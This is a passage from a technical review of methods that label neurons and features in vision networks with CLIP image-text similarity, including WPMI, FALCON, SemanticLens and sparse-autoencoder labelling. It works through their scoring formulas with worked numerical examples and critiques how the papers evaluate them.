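The last sum is the same for every word because each $Z_i$ is computed over the whole list. The factor $an$ is positive and also the same for every word. So without the base-rate term, WPMI ranks the words exactly as the mean image-text cosine does, for any positive $a$. With WPMI's published settings of $a=2$ and $n=28$, a difference of 0.01 in the mean cosine becomes a difference of 0.56 in the sum.

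The result requires a fixed set of images and embeddings of length 1. If the text embeddings kept their original lengths, each word's scores would be multiplied by the length of its embedding, and the ranking could differ from the ranking by mean cosine.

WPMI with $\lambda=0$ would thus show how well the mean cosine labels neurons, but the ablation reports only $\lambda=0.6$.

### What the base-rate term adds

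The mean cosine favours words that score high with almost every picture, as the text-only term showed. The base rate reduces this advantage. Divide WPMI by $an$ and leave out the sums of $\ln Z_i$, which we assume are about equal for all neurons. The score of word $m$ for neuron $k$ becomes

$$\bar c_{km}-\lambda\,b_m,\qquad b_m=\frac{1}{an}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}e^{\,an\,\bar c_{jm}}\Big),$$

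where $C$ is the set of neurons in the layer. The quantity $b_m$ is a kind of average of the word's mean cosines over the layer, in which the neurons that fit the word best count most.

In an invented example, a layer has 100 neurons, one of which responds to herons. On that neuron's images, the mean cosine is 0.25 for "photo" and 0.24 for "heron", so labelling the neuron by the highest mean cosine would give "photo". On the other 99 neurons' images, the mean cosine is 0.24 for "photo" and 0.17 for "heron".

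| Word | Mean cosine | $b_m$ | Mean cosine $-\,0.6\,b_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo | 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.106 |
| heron | 0.24 | 0.177 | 0.134 |

"Heron" now scores highest because it fits this neuron much better than it fits the rest of the layer. With $\lambda=0.6$, the term removes only part of a generic word's advantage, so a generic enough word could still score highest.

The base rate also makes a neuron's label depend on the other neurons in its layer. If many of them are dog neurons, the base rate of "dog" is higher, so the name of a particular breed is more likely to be chosen instead. The same neuron with the same top images could be labelled "dog" in a layer with few dog neurons and "komondor" in a layer with many. The label then describes how the neuron differs from the others in its layer as well as what its images show. Whether that is desirable depends on what the label is for.

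CIFAR-100 contains no pictures of dogs or birds, but with it as the probe set, CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird neurons in ResNet-50's final layer. It correctly labelled the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. WPMI's comparison across neurons may explain this. A heron's name presumably has a low cosine with such pictures, but under WPMI it only has to fit them better, relative to competing labels, than it fits the images of other neurons.

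Using a base rate doesn't help to distinguish two things that occur in the same images. In the early layers of ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "underwater" when it probably responds to blue, and another "zebra" when it probably responds to stripes. It also missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng point out that their method doesn't use where in the image a neuron activates, which would help to distinguish a background from an object. People who labelled the "underwater" neuron from its images made the same mistake.

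The method also can't find a label that isn't on the list. Oikarinen and Weng tried joining two words into one label, choosing from the 100 best single words for each neuron to keep the search manageable. They describe the first results as promising but not yet consistent.

### How soft membership limits one odd image

WPMI multiplies probabilities, so a single image on which a word is very improbable can rule the word out. SoftWPMI treats it as uncertain whether each image belongs in the neuron's set. If image $i$ has membership $w$, its contribution is

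$$\ln(1-w+w\,p_{im}) .$$

With $w=1$ this is $\ln p_{im}$, and with $w=0$ the image has no effect. For a membership $w$ between 0 and 1, the image's contribution can't fall below $\ln(1-w)$, however small the probability is. With the published settings, this lower limit is −6.2 for the top image and −3.5 for the 100th.

Suppose a neuron has ten top images, nine of herons and one of a truck. "Heron" has a probability of 0.5 on each heron picture and one in a million on the truck. "Outdoors" has a probability of 0.2 on all ten. The scores below leave out the base rate.

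| Label | WPMI | SoftWPMI, every membership 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| heron | −20.1 | −10.8 |
| outdoors | −16.1 | −15.7 |

The truck lowers the score for "heron" by 13.8 points under WPMI but only 4.6 under SoftWPMI, and this difference reverses the result. "Outdoors" would also have the higher mean cosine. At CLIP's logit scale of 100, these probabilities mean that the cosine for "heron" is 0.009 higher than for "outdoors" on each of the nine pictures but 0.122 lower on the truck.

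SoftWPMI's published settings use $a=10$ instead of 100, and this makes the probabilities far more even. With 20,000 words, the average probability is 0.00005, and a word whose cosine is 0.10 higher than another's is only 2.7 times as probable. If the embeddings have length 1, nearly every contribution is therefore close to its lower limit, where

$$\ln(1-w+w\,p_{im})\approx\ln(1-w)+\frac{w}{1-w}\,p_{im} .$$

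The first part is the same for every word, and the rest is a weighted sum of probabilities in which the top image has about 15 times the weight of the 100th. In this range, SoftWPMI resembles a weighted mean cosine with extra emphasis on the images a word fits best and a base rate subtracted. An odd image that a word doesn't fit can therefore lower the word's score by little more than a good fit would have added.

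Because $\lambda=1$ in SoftWPMI, the full score is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's expected probability on this neuron's images and the average of that value over the layer. Oikarinen and Weng call a neuron interpretable if its score exceeds 0.16, a cut-off they chose with the help of human ratings. Since $e^{0.16}$ is 1.17, the label has to be only 17% more probable for the neuron than for the layer on average. By this standard, 69.7% of the neurons they examined in a ResNet-18 and 77.8% of those in ResNet-50 are interpretable. We would expect such a low cut-off if the contributions lie close to their limits. With hard membership, a word that was twice as probable on each of 100 images would score 69 points higher.

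The same scores can also be used to find the neurons that match a given concept. In *Visualizing Intermediate Neurons of Convolutional Neural Networks via CLIP-Dissect*, a summer project at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Battikha, Luo and Pandya (2024) first checked CLIP-Dissect on intermediate layers against ground-truth labels, then used its output to build a website where people can search networks such as ResNet-50 for a concept.

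### FALCON: words from captions

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) describe FALCON in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. They match each of a neuron's images with captions from LAION-400M and then look for words that the captions share, instead of embedding candidate words one by one. They apply the method mainly to the last layer of networks trained without labels.

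The method starts with the images on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. It uses GradCAM, a gradient-based technique, to find the region that matters most in each image, and crops the image to that region. CLIP then picks the five captions with the highest cosine similarity to each crop. The candidate labels are the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases in these captions, except for general words such as "photo" and "background".

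For a given word, each image contributes the highest cosine among those of its five captions that contain the word, or 0 if none does. The word score is the average of these contributions over the $n$ images:

$$\text{score}(\text{word})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p}\,C_{ip}=f\times\bar C .$$

Here $C_{ip}$ is the cosine of image $i$ with caption $p$, counted as 0 if the caption doesn't contain the word. The average is the product of $f$, the share of images with the word in at least one of their captions, and $\bar C$, the mean of the best cosines on those images. Two words that appear in exactly the same captions get the same score, even if only one of them made the captions match the images.

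One neuron responds to komondors, large dogs with a white coat that hangs in cords. Its words have the following scores.

| Word | Score | After the removal step |
|---|---|---|
| white | 0.37 | removed |
| dog | 0.30 | removed |
| shaggy | 0.29 | kept |
| coat | 0.26 | kept |
| komondor | 0.20 | kept |
| corded | 0.16 | kept |

The scores mostly reflect how often a word occurs. If every matching caption had a cosine of 0.37, "white" would occur in the captions of every image and "komondor" in those of about 54%. A word would need to occur in the captions of only about 22% of the images to pass the published threshold of 0.08. A cosine of 0.37 would be high for CLIP, where matched photographs and captions average about 0.30, but this is unsurprising because the captions are the best five out of hundreds of millions.

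To remove words that are too general, Kalibhat and colleagues search the probe set for images that resemble the neuron's highly activating images but activate the neuron less. The neuron's activation on such an image must be below the neuron's average, and the activations of all the other neurons must have a dot product of at least 0.7 with their average over the highly activating images. FALCON extracts words from the images that meet both conditions in the same way, but without cropping, and deletes those words from the neuron's list.

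For the komondor neuron, the similar but weakly activating images also yield "white" and "dog", which leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". In another case, the weakly activating images show similar vans, and the neuron's remaining words include "ambulance" and "side".

Like WPMI's base rate, this step penalises words that fit too many images. The base rate is a gradual penalty that depends on the other neurons' top images, while FALCON deletes a word outright if it occurs for images that barely activate this neuron. Deletion can remove a true part of the description. A komondor is a white dog, and the neuron may well need to detect both properties before it responds. The final list is therefore better read as a description of what distinguishes the neuron's images from similar ones than as a full account of what activates it.

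The step also depends on finding suitable images. Kalibhat and colleagues show one case, involving a pair of neurons, in which there were none, so no words could be removed. The method as a whole requires more than ten strongly activating images. Only about 20% of the neurons in the networks they studied had that many at their chosen threshold, so they also used groups of neurons.

### SemanticLens: an average embedding and an empty prompt

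SemanticLens compares text with $\vartheta$, the average embedding of a neuron's cropped images. If the image embeddings have length 1, the cosine between a text and $\vartheta$ is the mean cosine divided by the mean resultant length, which is the same for every label. Both scores therefore choose the same label on the same images.

Dreyer and colleagues also subtract the cosine for an empty prompt. They embed each concept in several short phrases, such as "a ⟨concept⟩" and "an image of a close up of ⟨concept⟩", and average the results to get $t_m$. The same phrases without a concept give an empty-prompt embedding, $t_0$. The neuron's alignment with concept $m$ is

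$$A_m=\cos(t_m,\vartheta)-\cos(t_0,\vartheta) .$$

Subtracting the empty-prompt term doesn't change the order of the labels for a given neuron, because the term is the same for every label and cancels when we compare two of them, giving $A_m-A_l=\cos(t_m,\vartheta)-\cos(t_l,\vartheta)$. But the subtraction can change which neuron best matches a given label, which matters if, for example, we search for neurons that respond to watermarks.

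| | Cosine with "watermark" | Cosine with the empty prompt | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Neuron B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Neuron B has the higher cosine but also scores high with an empty phrase, so neuron A ranks first after the subtraction. The subtraction also affects which neurons get a label. In one analysis, Dreyer and colleagues filter out neurons whose best alignment is below 0.025, which here would exclude B but keep A.

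Some neurons score below the empty prompt because the right concept isn't on the list. Dreyer and colleagues examined such neurons in an ImageNet classifier and found ones for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. All three occur alongside oxen in the training pictures, and the classifier used them to recognise the class "ox". Researchers can thus use a high enough cut-off to find neurons that need a closer look, which would be easy to miss if every neuron were labelled with its best-scoring word, however poor the match.

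Dreyer and colleagues say that removing the influence of the empty template leads to more faithful labels. With the formula above, the improvement can't come from choosing a better label for a given neuron, so it would have to come from leaving some neurons unlabelled. Subtracting the empty-prompt embedding from the text embedding before taking the cosine would be a different matter. The score would be

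$$\frac{(t_m-t_0)\cdot\vartheta}{\lVert t_m-t_0\rVert\,\lVert\vartheta\rVert},$$

and the length $\lVert t_m-t_0\rVert$ varies from label to label, so the order could change.

The corrections described so far differ in whether they depend on the neuron, the label or both. The table applies when all the neurons are in one layer.

| Correction | Can change a neuron's top label | Can change which neuron fits a label best |
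|---|---|---|
| divide by the mean resultant length | no | yes |
| subtract the empty-prompt cosine | no | yes |
| subtract WPMI's base rate | yes | no |
| delete words found on similar, weakly activating images | yes | yes |

SemanticLens does not correct for words that score high with nearly every image. Its standard concept set, a curated list of colours, textures, animals, objects and the like, reduces this problem by leaving out most of these generic words.

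### Clustering a neuron's images first

All these methods can work poorly for a neuron that responds to unrelated things. In the earlier example of a neuron that fires for cellphones and rulers, "cellphone" scored no better on average than a vague label. If we first separate the phone images from the ruler images, "cellphone" has a cosine of 0.28 with the phone images, and the rulers can have their own label.

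*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a method called SIEVE. SIEVE first drops neurons without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. It then takes the top 20 images for each remaining neuron, crops them to the region with the highest activation and extracts a feature vector from each crop.

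The clustering starts with each crop in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. To decide when to stop, Ji and colleagues use the silhouette score, which is high when the crops in a cluster are close to one another and far from other clusters. They then label each cluster with the two concepts that have the highest mean image-text cosine. For one neuron in a vision transformer, SIEVE found two descriptions, while the methods it was compared with gave only one.

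The measured benefit of clustering is small. The table shows results for ResNet-50 with and without clustering, with the rest of the method unchanged. Both columns show how close the labels are to the class names of final-layer neurons.

| | CLIP text encoder | mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| without clustering | 0.782 | 0.442 |
| with clustering | 0.791 | 0.455 |

Ji and colleagues also tried thresholds from 4 to 12 for keeping a neuron. Changing only this threshold moved the first score between 0.781 and 0.799 and the second between 0.442 and 0.455, so the gain from clustering is no larger than the effect of an unrelated setting. But a benefit from clustering would be hard to see in the final layer, because each neuron there stands for one class. Clustering should help most with mixed neurons in earlier layers, which have no class name to compare with.

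It also has drawbacks. The silhouette score isn't defined for a single cluster, so unless a separate rule allows for one, even a neuron with one clear meaning gets at least two clusters and up to four labels. Dividing 20 images among several clusters leaves few in each, so which word scores highest depends more on chance. Ji and colleagues accept that some labels will be wrong and try to remove them afterwards by generating pictures of each concept and checking whether they activate the neuron.

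The mean cosine within each cluster still doesn't account for a word's base rate, meaning how high it scores with images in general. Splitting the images into clusters makes it easier for a specific word to rank first, but a word that scores high with every image will still score high in every cluster.

### Comparing a direction directly with text

Some neurons and features can be labelled without images. If a feature corresponds to a direction in CLIP's embedding space, we can compute that direction's cosine similarity with a text embedding directly.

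Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with features from sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's final image embeddings. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an embedding $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_f z_f\,d_f ,$$

where $z_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, $d_f$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and $b$ is a learned constant vector. Zaigrajew and colleagues compare each $d_f$ with the embeddings of a vocabulary and look for the word with the highest cosine.

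Taking the dot product with a text embedding $\hat t$ of length 1 shows what this cosine means:

$$x\cdot\hat t\approx b\cdot\hat t+\sum_f z_f\,(d_f\cdot\hat t) .$$

The cosine $d_f\cdot\hat t$ is how much one unit of the feature's activation raises the text's score with the image, before the embedding is rescaled to length 1. Generic words like "photograph" score relatively high with all images. If the constant $b$ is close to the average image embedding, it accounts for this advantage, so the advantage adds little to the word's cosine with $d_f$. The mean cosine with top-activating images still includes all of it.

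Zaigrajew and colleagues report more than 120 concepts that passed their checks in both images and texts. That is only about 3% of the features even in their smallest autoencoder, which has 4,096. The remaining features may still be meaningful. Some may represent something the vocabulary has no word for, and the strict checks may have rejected others that had a reasonable label.

Such a label can fail because the direction $d_f$ describes what a feature adds to the embedding, while a separate set of learned weights determines which images activate it. A feature may push an embedding towards "beach" but respond to only a few kinds of beach picture, or to something usually found near a beach. Looking at the top-activating images would reveal this mismatch, which the cosine with the word doesn't measure.

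Some word always has the highest cosine, even with a direction that has no meaning. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosines between a random direction and evenly spread word embeddings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.036, and the highest of 20,000 independent cosines would be about 0.14. Real word embeddings are crowded together, so this figure is only a guide, but a cosine of 0.14 need not indicate a match. The embeddings of all texts also share a large common component, so a feature that points partly along it has a higher cosine with every word. This doesn't change the feature's best word, but it makes a single threshold for all features unreliable.

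Finally, the method needs a direction in the shared space. A neuron in an ordinary image classifier has none, and a neuron inside CLIP has one only after its effect has been traced to the output. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, do this for versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet. In these models, neurons affect the embedding through several attention heads in a final pooling layer. They found that a single direction can approximate each neuron's contribution through each head, and they match that direction with text. Each neuron therefore has one direction per head, and these directions can match different words. Only a small share of the neuron-head pairs contributes much to the output, which limits how many need a label.

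## Scoring groups of neurons and clusters of images

A group of neurons can have a high average score because of how researchers formed it. If they group neurons by the similarity of their labels, the average cosine between those labels is guaranteed to be high. They can also group neurons that respond to the same pictures, have similar average image embeddings, or affect the same output of the network. Each method makes some results unsurprising, though others can still be tested.

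### Neurons that respond to the same images

Kalibhat and colleagues turned to groups of neurons because only about 20% of single neurons had enough strongly activating images for FALCON. The share ranged from 0.7% in a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images to 25.6% in one trained without labels using BYOL. An activation counted as strong if it was at least 16 standard deviations above the layer's average. The 20% therefore measures how many neurons passed a strict activation test, although the paper's abstract presents it as a limit on how much individual neurons can explain. Some neurons that passed had no recognisable theme.

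Pairs of neurons often seemed easier to interpret than single neurons. In a network trained with DINO, another method that needs no labels, neuron 763 responded to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater coral, and neuron 1927 responded to rockets and morel mushrooms. The pictures that strongly activated both neurons showed only the texture of morels. When Kalibhat and colleagues paired neuron 763 with neuron 1007 instead, the shared pictures showed coral patterns.

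We expect some of this improvement from the selection alone. Suppose half of a neuron's images show mushrooms and half show coral, with cosines of 0.8 within a kind and 0.3 between kinds, as in the example of cellphones and rulers. The mean pairwise cosine is then 0.55. If a second neuron responds to mushrooms but not coral, requiring both neurons to be active leaves only the mushrooms, and the mean rises to 0.8. A filter for brown pictures might raise the mean by a similar amount, though it has nothing to do with the network.

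Removing half of the images at random leaves the mean pairwise cosine unchanged on average. But almost any second condition related to the pictures' content will remove some kinds of picture more than others, which can raise the mean. A fair test would pair the first neuron with many other neurons, keep the number of remaining images equal, and check whether the chosen pair stands out. Kalibhat and colleagues don't report such a comparison. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs, so a few striking examples are easy to find.

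They also describe an automatic search that lists, for each probe image, all the neurons the image strongly activates. Images with exactly the same list form a group. A group counts as interpretable if it has more than ten images and their mean CLIP image-image cosine exceeds a threshold. The search found 293 such groups in a network trained with SimCLR, another method that doesn't use labels, and 91 in the ResNet-50 trained with labels. Many groups had only one or two neurons on their list, and the longest list had nine.

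In the published pseudocode, the mean includes each image's cosine similarity with itself. For random photographs in CLIP, this adds about 0.05 to the mean for a group of 11 images and 0.005 for a group of 100, so small groups pass the threshold more easily.

A group's label applies only to images that activate every neuron in it. "Morel" fits the images that activate both neurons 763 and 1927, but neuron 1927 also responds to rockets, which the label doesn't cover.

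### Neurons with similar labels

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) group neurons by comparing their descriptions. Their labelling method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions a neuron's top-activating images and has a language model condense the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes ten images from each candidate, and the neuron's responses to these images help decide which candidate becomes the label.

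They applied the grouping to a network trained on aerial photographs. For each pair of neurons, they averaged the CLIP text-text cosines between every candidate description of one neuron and every candidate description of the other. They counted two neurons as similar if this average was at least 0.8.

How much agreement does a cosine of 0.8 imply? The grades of final-layer labels in ResNet-50 give some idea.

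| Labelling method | Average cosine with class name, CLIP text encoder | Same, mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 words | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The grades span 0.10 with CLIP and 0.25 with mpnet. Network Dissection's labels are far from the class names according to mpnet, yet in CLIP they average only about 0.1 below the threshold for similar neurons. If their individual cosines had a standard deviation of 0.1, an invented figure, about 14% of these labels would reach 0.8. (The last row has an advantage, since the word list can contain the correct class name. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection out of their own comparison for this reason.)

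Even unrelated captions have an average cosine of about 0.5 in CLIP, and questions of similar form average 0.73. The same language model wrote all the candidate descriptions, so shared phrasing probably raises their cosines too. The average for randomly chosen pairs of neurons in the same layer would show how selective the threshold is.

Averaging over the candidates has the opposite effect. Suppose two neurons have the same five descriptions, and each description has a cosine of 0.70 with the other four. Of the 25 pairings between the neurons, five are of identical texts and have a cosine of 1, and the other 20 have a cosine of 0.70. The average is 0.76, so the rule treats the two neurons as different. Two neurons with identical descriptions count as a match only if those descriptions have an average cosine of at least 0.75 with one another.

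This may partly explain why Bai and colleagues found clear concepts in the larger groups and vague ones in the smaller groups. A neuron without a clear theme is likely to get varied descriptions, which lower its average cosine with every other neuron.

They then tested whether the ungrouped neurons contributed to the network's accuracy. They removed those neurons from one layer at a time, retrained the classifier that uses the network's output, and compared the result with removing the same number of neurons at random. The ungrouped neurons made up 23% to 59% of a layer. Accuracy was 71.1% to 72.0% without them, 69.0% to 71.0% after random removal, and 71.6% for the full network. The differences are small, but in all five layers accuracy was higher after removing ungrouped neurons than after removing random ones. This is better evidence for the grouping than any similarity between labels,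 because classification accuracy doesn't depend on a text encoder.

However, a group's size is a poor guide to its importance. In a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT satellite photographs, 41.7% of the neurons in one layer had labels related to fishing, but removing them all did not change the accuracy for any of the ten classes. The probe set also contained ordinary photographs, so these neurons may respond to fishing scenes there and hardly at all to satellite images. Removing the 29.7% of neurons with labels related to pink or purple cut average accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. This shows that the network's accuracy depends on these neurons. It does not show that the labels fully describe them or that colour is an illegitimate clue, although Bai and colleagues call these colours spurious.

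### Neurons with similar image embeddings

Dreyer and colleagues define three scores from SemanticLens's image embeddings, none of which involves text. The first, clarity, is the mean pairwise cosine between one neuron's images. Redundancy compares the average embeddings $\vartheta_k$ of $m$ neurons:

$$\text{redundancy}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k}\cos(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j).$$

It finds each neuron's most similar partner and averages those highest cosines. Polysemanticity is meant to detect neurons that respond to unrelated things. It compares the two clusters, $A$ and $B$, into which a neuron's images are sorted:

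$$\text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{i\in A}v_i,\ \sum_{i\in B}v_i\Big).$$

The score is near 0 if the clusters have the same average direction and rises as the directions diverge. An invented example with 30 images, each with an embedding of length 1, shows that clarity alone can't distinguish a neuron with two themes from a neuron with one loose theme.

| Images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
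|---|---|---|
| 15 cellphones and 15 rulers, cosine 0.8 within a kind and 0.3 between kinds | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 30 images, every pair 0.54, divided into 15 and 15 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| the same 30 images, divided into 29 and 1 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Averaging 29 images removes most of the random variation that a single image keeps, so the average and the single image point in rather different directions even though the images have no second theme. Reporting cluster sizes with the score is therefore useful.

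The redundancy score depends heavily on the baseline similarity, which is about 0.96 between the average embeddings of random sets of 30 photographs in CLIP. Taking each neuron's closest partner raises the score further, especially in larger layers, where there are more partners to choose from. Dreyer and colleagues found higher redundancy in larger, wider networks such as ResNet-101, and suggest that extra neurons leave room for duplicates. That may be true, but the wider choice of partners would produce some of the difference even without real duplicates. Scoring 512 randomly drawn neurons from a wide layer, with partners chosen only from that sample, and comparing the result with the score for all 512 neurons in a narrow layer would remove this effect.

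Their measure of how much of one model's knowledge a second model shares has the same problem. For each neuron in the first model, it takes the highest cosine with any neuron in the second, then averages these values. Swapping the models can change the result, and a second model with more neurons has more chances of a close match.

Two neurons with similar embeddings may also have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The patterns are similar in meaning, but a classifier that has to tell the animals apart may use different visual details for each.

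Among networks trained on ImageNet, they found that ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They attribute this to the ReLU steps in ResNets, which tie a high activation to a particular pattern in the input. But their usual cropping method wasn't available for transformers, so they cropped those images using an approximation based on enlarged activation maps. If those crops contained more background, the transformers' clarity would be lower for a reason unrelated to their neurons.

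Changing one training setting within the same architecture avoids this problem. Drop-out, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made the neurons of a VGG-13 network clearer but also more redundant over eight training runs. It had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. A penalty that pushes most activations toward zero improved all three scores.

### Neurons that affect the same output

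In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) group neurons by what they do inside the network, without using image-text cosines. They start with the output neuron for one class, such as "bee", and collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then look in the previous layer for the neurons whose removal would most change this set of patches. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimate each neuron's influence from gradients and keep the top 16. Repeating this layer by layer produces a tree of influential neurons.

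To form groups, Cao and colleagues first cluster each neuron's top patches by the activations those patches produce in the layer. A neuron that responds to both petals and leaves would have two clusters of patches. They then cluster these clusters across neurons. Neurons with patches in the same final cluster form a group, so one neuron can belong to several groups. Afterwards, they use GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to name the groups.

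They score how strongly an image $x$ activates a group $G$ with a geometric mean:

$$M(x)=\Big(\prod_{s\in G}\frac{|\phi_s(x)|}{\max\phi_s}\Big)^{1/|G|},$$

where $\phi_s(x)$ is the activation of neuron $s$ and $\max\phi_s$ is its highest activation on the dataset. If three neurons are at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 of their maximum, the geometric mean is 0.34 and the arithmetic mean is 0.62. Three neurons at 0.62 each would have the same arithmetic mean but a geometric mean of 0.62. The geometric mean is thus a gradual version of FALCON's requirement that all the neurons be active, and it makes a group's highest-scoring images more alike for the same reason.

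The low activation matters less in a larger group. With nine neurons at 0.9 and one at 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.67. But a neuron at exactly 0 makes the score 0 in a group of any size, so a single wrongly included neuron can hide a feature that all the others detect. The geometric mean is, however, less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a neuron's maximum. If one extreme image doubles the maximum of one neuron in a group of three, the scores of all the other images are multiplied by 0.79, so their order stays the same. An arithmetic mean could change the order.

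Cao and colleagues tested the influential neurons by switching them off. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, this reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the influential neurons also preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. These results support the choice of neurons but not their division into groups. Testing the division would require shuffling the influential neurons among the groups and comparing the effects of removing the real and shuffled groups.

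A case study comes closer to such a test. Earlier work had used captions to argue that ResNet-50 relies on flower petals to recognise bees. In a late layer, Cao and colleagues found separate groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most pictures wrongly classified as bees scored high on the petal and background groups. Switching off either group drastically changed the predictions, and the pictures whose "bee" output fell most contained the matching feature. An average cosine between the word "petals" and a group's images could have suggested the same name for the group, but it could not have suggested that the network used petals to recognise bees.

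### Averages over layers and whole models

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole sparse autoencoder by averaging the best-label scores of all its features. A feature's best-label score is CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI for the highest-scoring word. SoftWPMI compares how well the word fits the feature with how well it fits the whole layer, and is not a cosine similarity.

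They began with an autoencoder of 65,536 features trained on CLIP's image encoder. They kept 30,000 features, removing those that did worst on a combination of the best-label score and steerability, and added new features trained to represent chosen concepts. To measure steerability, they set one feature to a high value, had the generative model LLaVA describe its visual input in one word, and compared the answer with the feature's label. The figures below come from tests with all other features set to zero.

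| Features | Mean best-label score | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| all original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| removed | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| newly added | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| final autoencoder (kept and added) | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The mean best-label score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, but the kept features already averaged 0.238. Removing low-scoring features therefore accounts for about 93% of the increase, and removal doesn't make the remaining features easier to label. A smaller set of clearer features may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that training made the features clearer.

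The best-label score also depends on how much the neurons in a layer differ. If all 100 neurons in a layer respond to exactly the same pictures of herons, "heron" fits each neuron perfectly but no better than it fits the layer as a whole, so every neuron's score for "heron" is 0. A low average can therefore mean that the neurons are hard to describe or that they resemble one another.

A high best-label score is a weak predictor of steerability. In the original autoencoder, 38.7% of features had above-average best-label scores and 43.9% had above-average steerability. Both were above average for 18.8% of features, close to the 17.0% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

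Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the share of words in a list that were the best label of at least one feature. It was 96.3% for 1,197 visual concepts and 28.0% for the 20,000 most common English words. These shares can't be compared as measures of what the features represent, because a longer list contains more near-synonyms and abstract words, and "dogs" can't be the best label wherever "dog" scores higher. Kulkarni and colleagues take the lower share as a sign that the autoencoder misses many concepts, but the number of different labels rose from 1,153 to 5,596 with the longer list.

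Layers are also harder to compare if the cut-off for an acceptable label varies between them. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons in four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They kept the neurons that scored above their layer's average, instead of using the fixed cut-off of 0.16 that Oikarinen and Weng suggest. This left an average of 309 to 331 neurons per layer, depending on the model.

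Dorszewski and colleagues cite the similar counts as evidence that labels in early layers are as reliable as those in late layers. The counts can't show this, because if every score in a layer were halved, the layer's average would halve too and the same neurons would pass. They acknowledge elsewhere that their cut-off can hide differences between layers and models. The average cut-off was about 0.17 for three of the transformers and 0.21 for DINOv2, so DINOv2 would have more labelled neurons under a fixed rule.

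The main finding of Dorszewski and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. Colours were the most common kind of label in the first layers, textures became common in the middle, and objects and living things dominated later. They report the same pattern with a fixed cut-off. The number of different labels also roughly doubled from early to late layers, but this is partly because of the vocabulary. Their labels include only 45 colour words, compared with 449 words for objects and machines, so the labels in a layer of colour neurons have to repeat. For example, "green" occurs 19 times in the first layer of one model.

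The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues uses no vocabulary because it is a weighted average of cosines between pairs of images. If the weight of a pair is the product of the two images' activations, the score depends strongly on how often a neuron's activation is exactly zero and how often it is only close to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 50 similar images and 0.01 on the other 49,950 images in the probe set. Each unrelated image has little weight, but there are so many of them that pairs among the 50 similar images make up only 0.8% of the total weight, and the score is close to the baseline. If the weak activations were exactly 0, only the 50 similar images would count.

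Sparse autoencoders set most activations to 0, so this weighting may give their features higher scores than ordinary neurons even if the top-activating images are equally similar to one another. Comparing the two on the same number of top images would show how much of a difference in scores comes from images with zero activation.

The two averages can also rank models differently. Kulkarni and colleagues found that an autoencoder for the image generator UnCLIP had a much lower best-label score than the one for LLaVA (0.058 against 0.154) but slightly higher monosemanticity (0.540 against 0.517). A feature's images can resemble one another even when no word on the list fits them, so neither average can replace the other.

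### Captions for clusters of images

Researchers also caption groups of images that no neuron selected, such as pictures on which two models disagree. To counter the advantage of generic captions, ModelDiff, a method for comparing models trained in different ways, subtracts each caption's mean cosine over the whole dataset. Write $\bar v_C$ for the average image embedding in the cluster and $\bar v_D$ for the average in the dataset. With embeddings of length 1, the score of a caption with embedding $\hat t$ is

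$$\bar v_C\cdot\hat t-\bar v_D\cdot\hat t=(\bar v_C-\bar v_D)\cdot\hat t .$$

The correction works like WPMI's base rate, except that it averages over all images instead of the other neurons' images and removes the full average.

The size of a cluster affects its score because the cluster is part of the dataset. If the cluster makes up a share $q$ of the images, the difference between its mean and the dataset's mean is $1-q$ times the difference between its mean and the mean of the remaining images. For a cluster containing half the dataset, a caption's score is therefore half what it would be if the cluster were compared with only the other half. This doesn't change which caption scores highest for that cluster, but it makes large clusters seem less distinctive than small ones.

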